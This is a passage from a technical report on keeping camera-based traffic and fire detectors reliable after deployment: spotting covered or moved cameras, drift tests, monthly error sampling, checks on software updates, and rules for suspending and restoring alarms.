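4. It sends one alert, then stays silent until a normal frame arrives. Flagged frames never enter the reference.

Suppose the reference has a brightness of 110 and a texture of 10, and someone puts a bag over the camera. Brightness falls to 80 and texture to 2, so the monitor sends an alert. If the monitor added the new frames to its reference, it would treat the covered view as normal after 12 frames. In a test, the monitor kept recognising a lasting cover when it added only clean frames to its reference, but stopped when it added all frames.

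The monitor detected 94% of the covered lenses and 49% of the sudden scene changes in simulation, which together give the 71% detection rate mentioned earlier. It also raised false alerts on 6.9% of the harmless sequences in the same test.

The monitor's stated limitation is that it can't detect when a camera has only been turned or shifted, because another stretch of the same street can have much the same brightness and texture. It raised an alert on 3 of 80 such sequences, the same rate as on sequences where nothing had happened. It would probably also miss dirt that builds up gradually, since each slightly dirtier frame still counts as clean and is added to the reference. The deployer should therefore also keep a fixed set of pictures from the test period and compare new ones with them each month.

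Software can detect that a camera has turned by matching small landmarks, such as the corners of buildings, between an old picture and a new one. Zuo and colleagues used this method to sort pictures from New York's movable cameras by view. They treated two pictures as the same view if the estimated angle between them was at most 10 degrees. That tolerance is accurate enough for counting traffic, but too coarse for an alarm that depends on lane markings.

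Landmark matching can also raise many false alerts. Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (2026), in *Poster*, compared each new picture with eight normal ones taken at different times of day and in different weather. Their method classified 90.5% of test pictures correctly, but flagged a picture as rotated only if the rotation exceeded 50 degrees. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about one normal picture in ten. At that rate, 100 cameras checked hourly would produce over 200 false alerts a day. A neural network classified 99.75% correctly, but would need new training pictures whenever someone repositioned the camera.

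### Comparing recent footage with the test period

Statistical drift detection looks for changes that nobody listed in advance. Xu describes the usual method, which reduces each image to a few numbers and tests whether two sets of images plausibly come from the same distribution. The numbers can describe the image itself, the detector's internal features, or its confidence scores.

Here is an invented example that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The deployer takes the confidence scores of 200 cars from the test period and 200 from last week, and calculates the share of each group at or below each score:

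| Score | Test period | Last week | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 0.6 | 20% | 34% | 14 points |
| 0.7 | 38% | 55% | 17 points |
| 0.8 | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 90% | 94% | 4 points |

The test uses only the largest gap, which is 17 points. If nothing has changed, the largest gap between groups of *n* and *m* cars exceeds 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*)) about 5% of the time. For two groups of 200, this limit is 13.6 points, so the 17-point gap triggers an alert. Each car should count only once, because frames of the same car aren't independent.

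The result depends on the sample size. With 50 cars in each group, the limit is 27 points and the same gap raises no alert. With 20,000, the limit is 1.4 points, and a slightly cloudier week could trigger an alert. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) similarly found that drift tools generally detected more shifts when they compared more satellite images at a time. A city that ran the test weekly on 100 cameras would also get about five alerts a week by chance.

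Many real changes are harmless too, and the size of a change doesn't show how much harm it does. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a frozen tumour-recognition model on tissue images from two unfamiliar hospitals. By one measure, images from the hospital with a Hamamatsu scanner differed from the reference images by about 130 times the normal variation, and the model's AUC (how well it separates tumours from normal tissue) fell by about 0.25. Images from the hospital with a Philips scanner differed by about 270 times the normal variation, yet the AUC rose slightly.

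A drift alert is still a good reason to look at some footage. *WildFit* (2024), a system for wildlife cameras, tests separately for changes in the background and in the mix of animals it predicts. A significant change triggers a validation step, and the system retrains the model only if that step shows retraining is needed.

Drift detection can also fail to raise an alarm when a detector gets worse. If dirt hides the far half of the road, the detector draws no boxes there, but the scores of the nearby cars stay the same. The average score may even rise, because the missing distant cars tended to score low. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* finds that one common family of methods for estimating accuracy from a detector's own outputs tends to overestimate it after a shift.

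If a traffic detector starts missing cars, its counts will fall, and the deployer could notice this by comparing them with counts from a road sensor. Fires are too rare for this check. If a fire appears on a camera once in ten years, a detector that can no longer recognise smoke will usually have the same record as a working one, with no real fire alarms and normal scores for everything else.

Newer monitors are designed to predict errors rather than detect change. The monitor in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) samples slightly different versions of a model's final layer and raises an alert when they disagree with the model more than they did on familiar data. It is meant to ignore changes that don't reduce accuracy, but it requires a specially trained final layer, which a downloaded detector won't have.

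Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, damaged labelled images in 17 ways, such as blur and fog, and trained a monitor to estimate a person detector's recall and false alarms from the detector's internal signals, without changing the detector. The best threshold fell from about 0.27 on clean images to 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones. Using the monitor to set the threshold for each image raised the average F1 score from 0.641 to 0.660, close to the 0.662 possible with the best fixed threshold for each condition. This could help a city notice that new compression settings have made its threshold too high, but nobody has shown that it works for rare fires.

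### Measuring the errors themselves

Johansen and colleagues point out that deployed detectors usually can't measure their own performance, so someone has to label new footage regularly. Each month, reviewers should check the alarms and a random sample of footage without alarms. The sample should have the same proportions of day and night footage each month, or the longer nights in November will look like a fault in the detector.

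The 100-camera city in the worked plan allows 0.01 false fire alarms per camera-day, or 30 a month. If false alarms are independent and occur at that rate, the city would get 45 or more in fewer than one month in 100. To check vehicle detection, reviewers could label 300 vehicles in random frames each month. If the detector still finds 90% of vehicles, it will find fewer than 260 of those 300 in only about one month in 40.

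Emergency call logs are the main check on missed fires, but they accumulate slowly. With one visible fire per ten camera-years, 100 cameras see about ten fires a year. If the true detection rate were 80%, the system would miss five or more of the ten about one year in 30. The city can't wait for enough fires to tell whether the detection rate has dropped, so it should examine every missed fire individually. If the cause was a dirty lens or a misplaced mask, other cameras may have the same problem.

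Replaying stored test clips shows whether a software update has broken something. Suppose the old detector found the event in 180 of 200 clips and the new one finds it in 184. The new detector could have found the event in 16 clips where the old one missed it, and missed it in 12 where the old one found it. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these new misses "negative flips", and in this case the negative flip rate is 12/200, or 6%. If most of the 12 clips show motorcycles at night, the city should reject the update despite the higher total.

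The deployer can also replay a few clips every night with the settings unchanged. The boxes should be nearly identical each time, so a clear difference means the software has changed, perhaps through an automatic update. Replay can't reveal a dirty lens or new camera firmware. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (2022) warns that even small changes in the input can affect a model, so a city should install new firmware on a few cameras first and stage events in front of them.

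The deployer should also repeat some of the staged events from the original test. The 100-camera city could stage a stopped vehicle at 25 cameras each quarter, which covers every camera in a year, and repeat a few of the tunnel fire tests each time.

### When to suspend an alarm

There is no established schedule for these checks. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, describe best practice as nascent and list how often to monitor as an open question. The rules below are a reasonable starting point, and the deployer should agree on them before the alarms go live:

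| Event | Immediate action | Condition for restoring the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens or moved view | Suspend the camera automatically | Someone restores the view and checks the masks and lane markings; a staged event if the camera or its mounting has changed |
| Roadworks or a new layout | Suspend the stopped-vehicle alarm there | New markings and a staged stop |
| New firmware or compression | Suspend the affected cameras | Staged events on a sample of them, then two weeks in shadow mode without a clear rise in false alarms |
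| New detector, threshold or alarm rule | Keep the old version live and run the new one in shadow mode | Replayed clips without serious losses, then a new local validation |
| Too many false alarms in a month | Suspend the worst cameras, or all if the increase is general | A fix and a new count on fresh footage |
| Missed event in clear view | Examine the clip within a day; suspend if the cause persists | A fix and a staged event |
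| Drift alert alone | Leave the alarm on and label a sample within a week | Not needed unless the sample shows more errors |

A deployer shouldn't automatically suspend an alarm after a single miss, because a system approved with a 90% detection rate will miss one event in ten even when it works as tested.

Suspending a camera only has to stop the automatic response to its alarms. If the detector still works reasonably well, its alarms can go to an operator, who decides what to do. If the camera is covered or pointing the wrong way, or nobody knows how well the detector works, the alarms should go back to shadow mode. The software should suspend a camera automatically, but a person should restore it, preferably someone other than the supplier.

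Operators also need to see which cameras are suspended, because a suspended camera and a quiet street both produce no alarms. They can then check those cameras by eye. An operator who looks at each picture for five seconds can check 12 suspended cameras in a minute, and will see a stopped car after about 30 seconds on average. Checking all 100 cameras takes more than eight minutes, so the average delay is over four minutes. Suspending every camera therefore requires more staff, extra road patrols or, in a tunnel, a lower speed limit. Certified fire alarms and emergency phones must stay in service throughout.

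The city should count suspended time when it reports how well the system works. If the detector finds 90% of events but the average camera is suspended for a fifth of the time, the automatic alarm covers only about 72% of events, and the fallback has to catch the rest.
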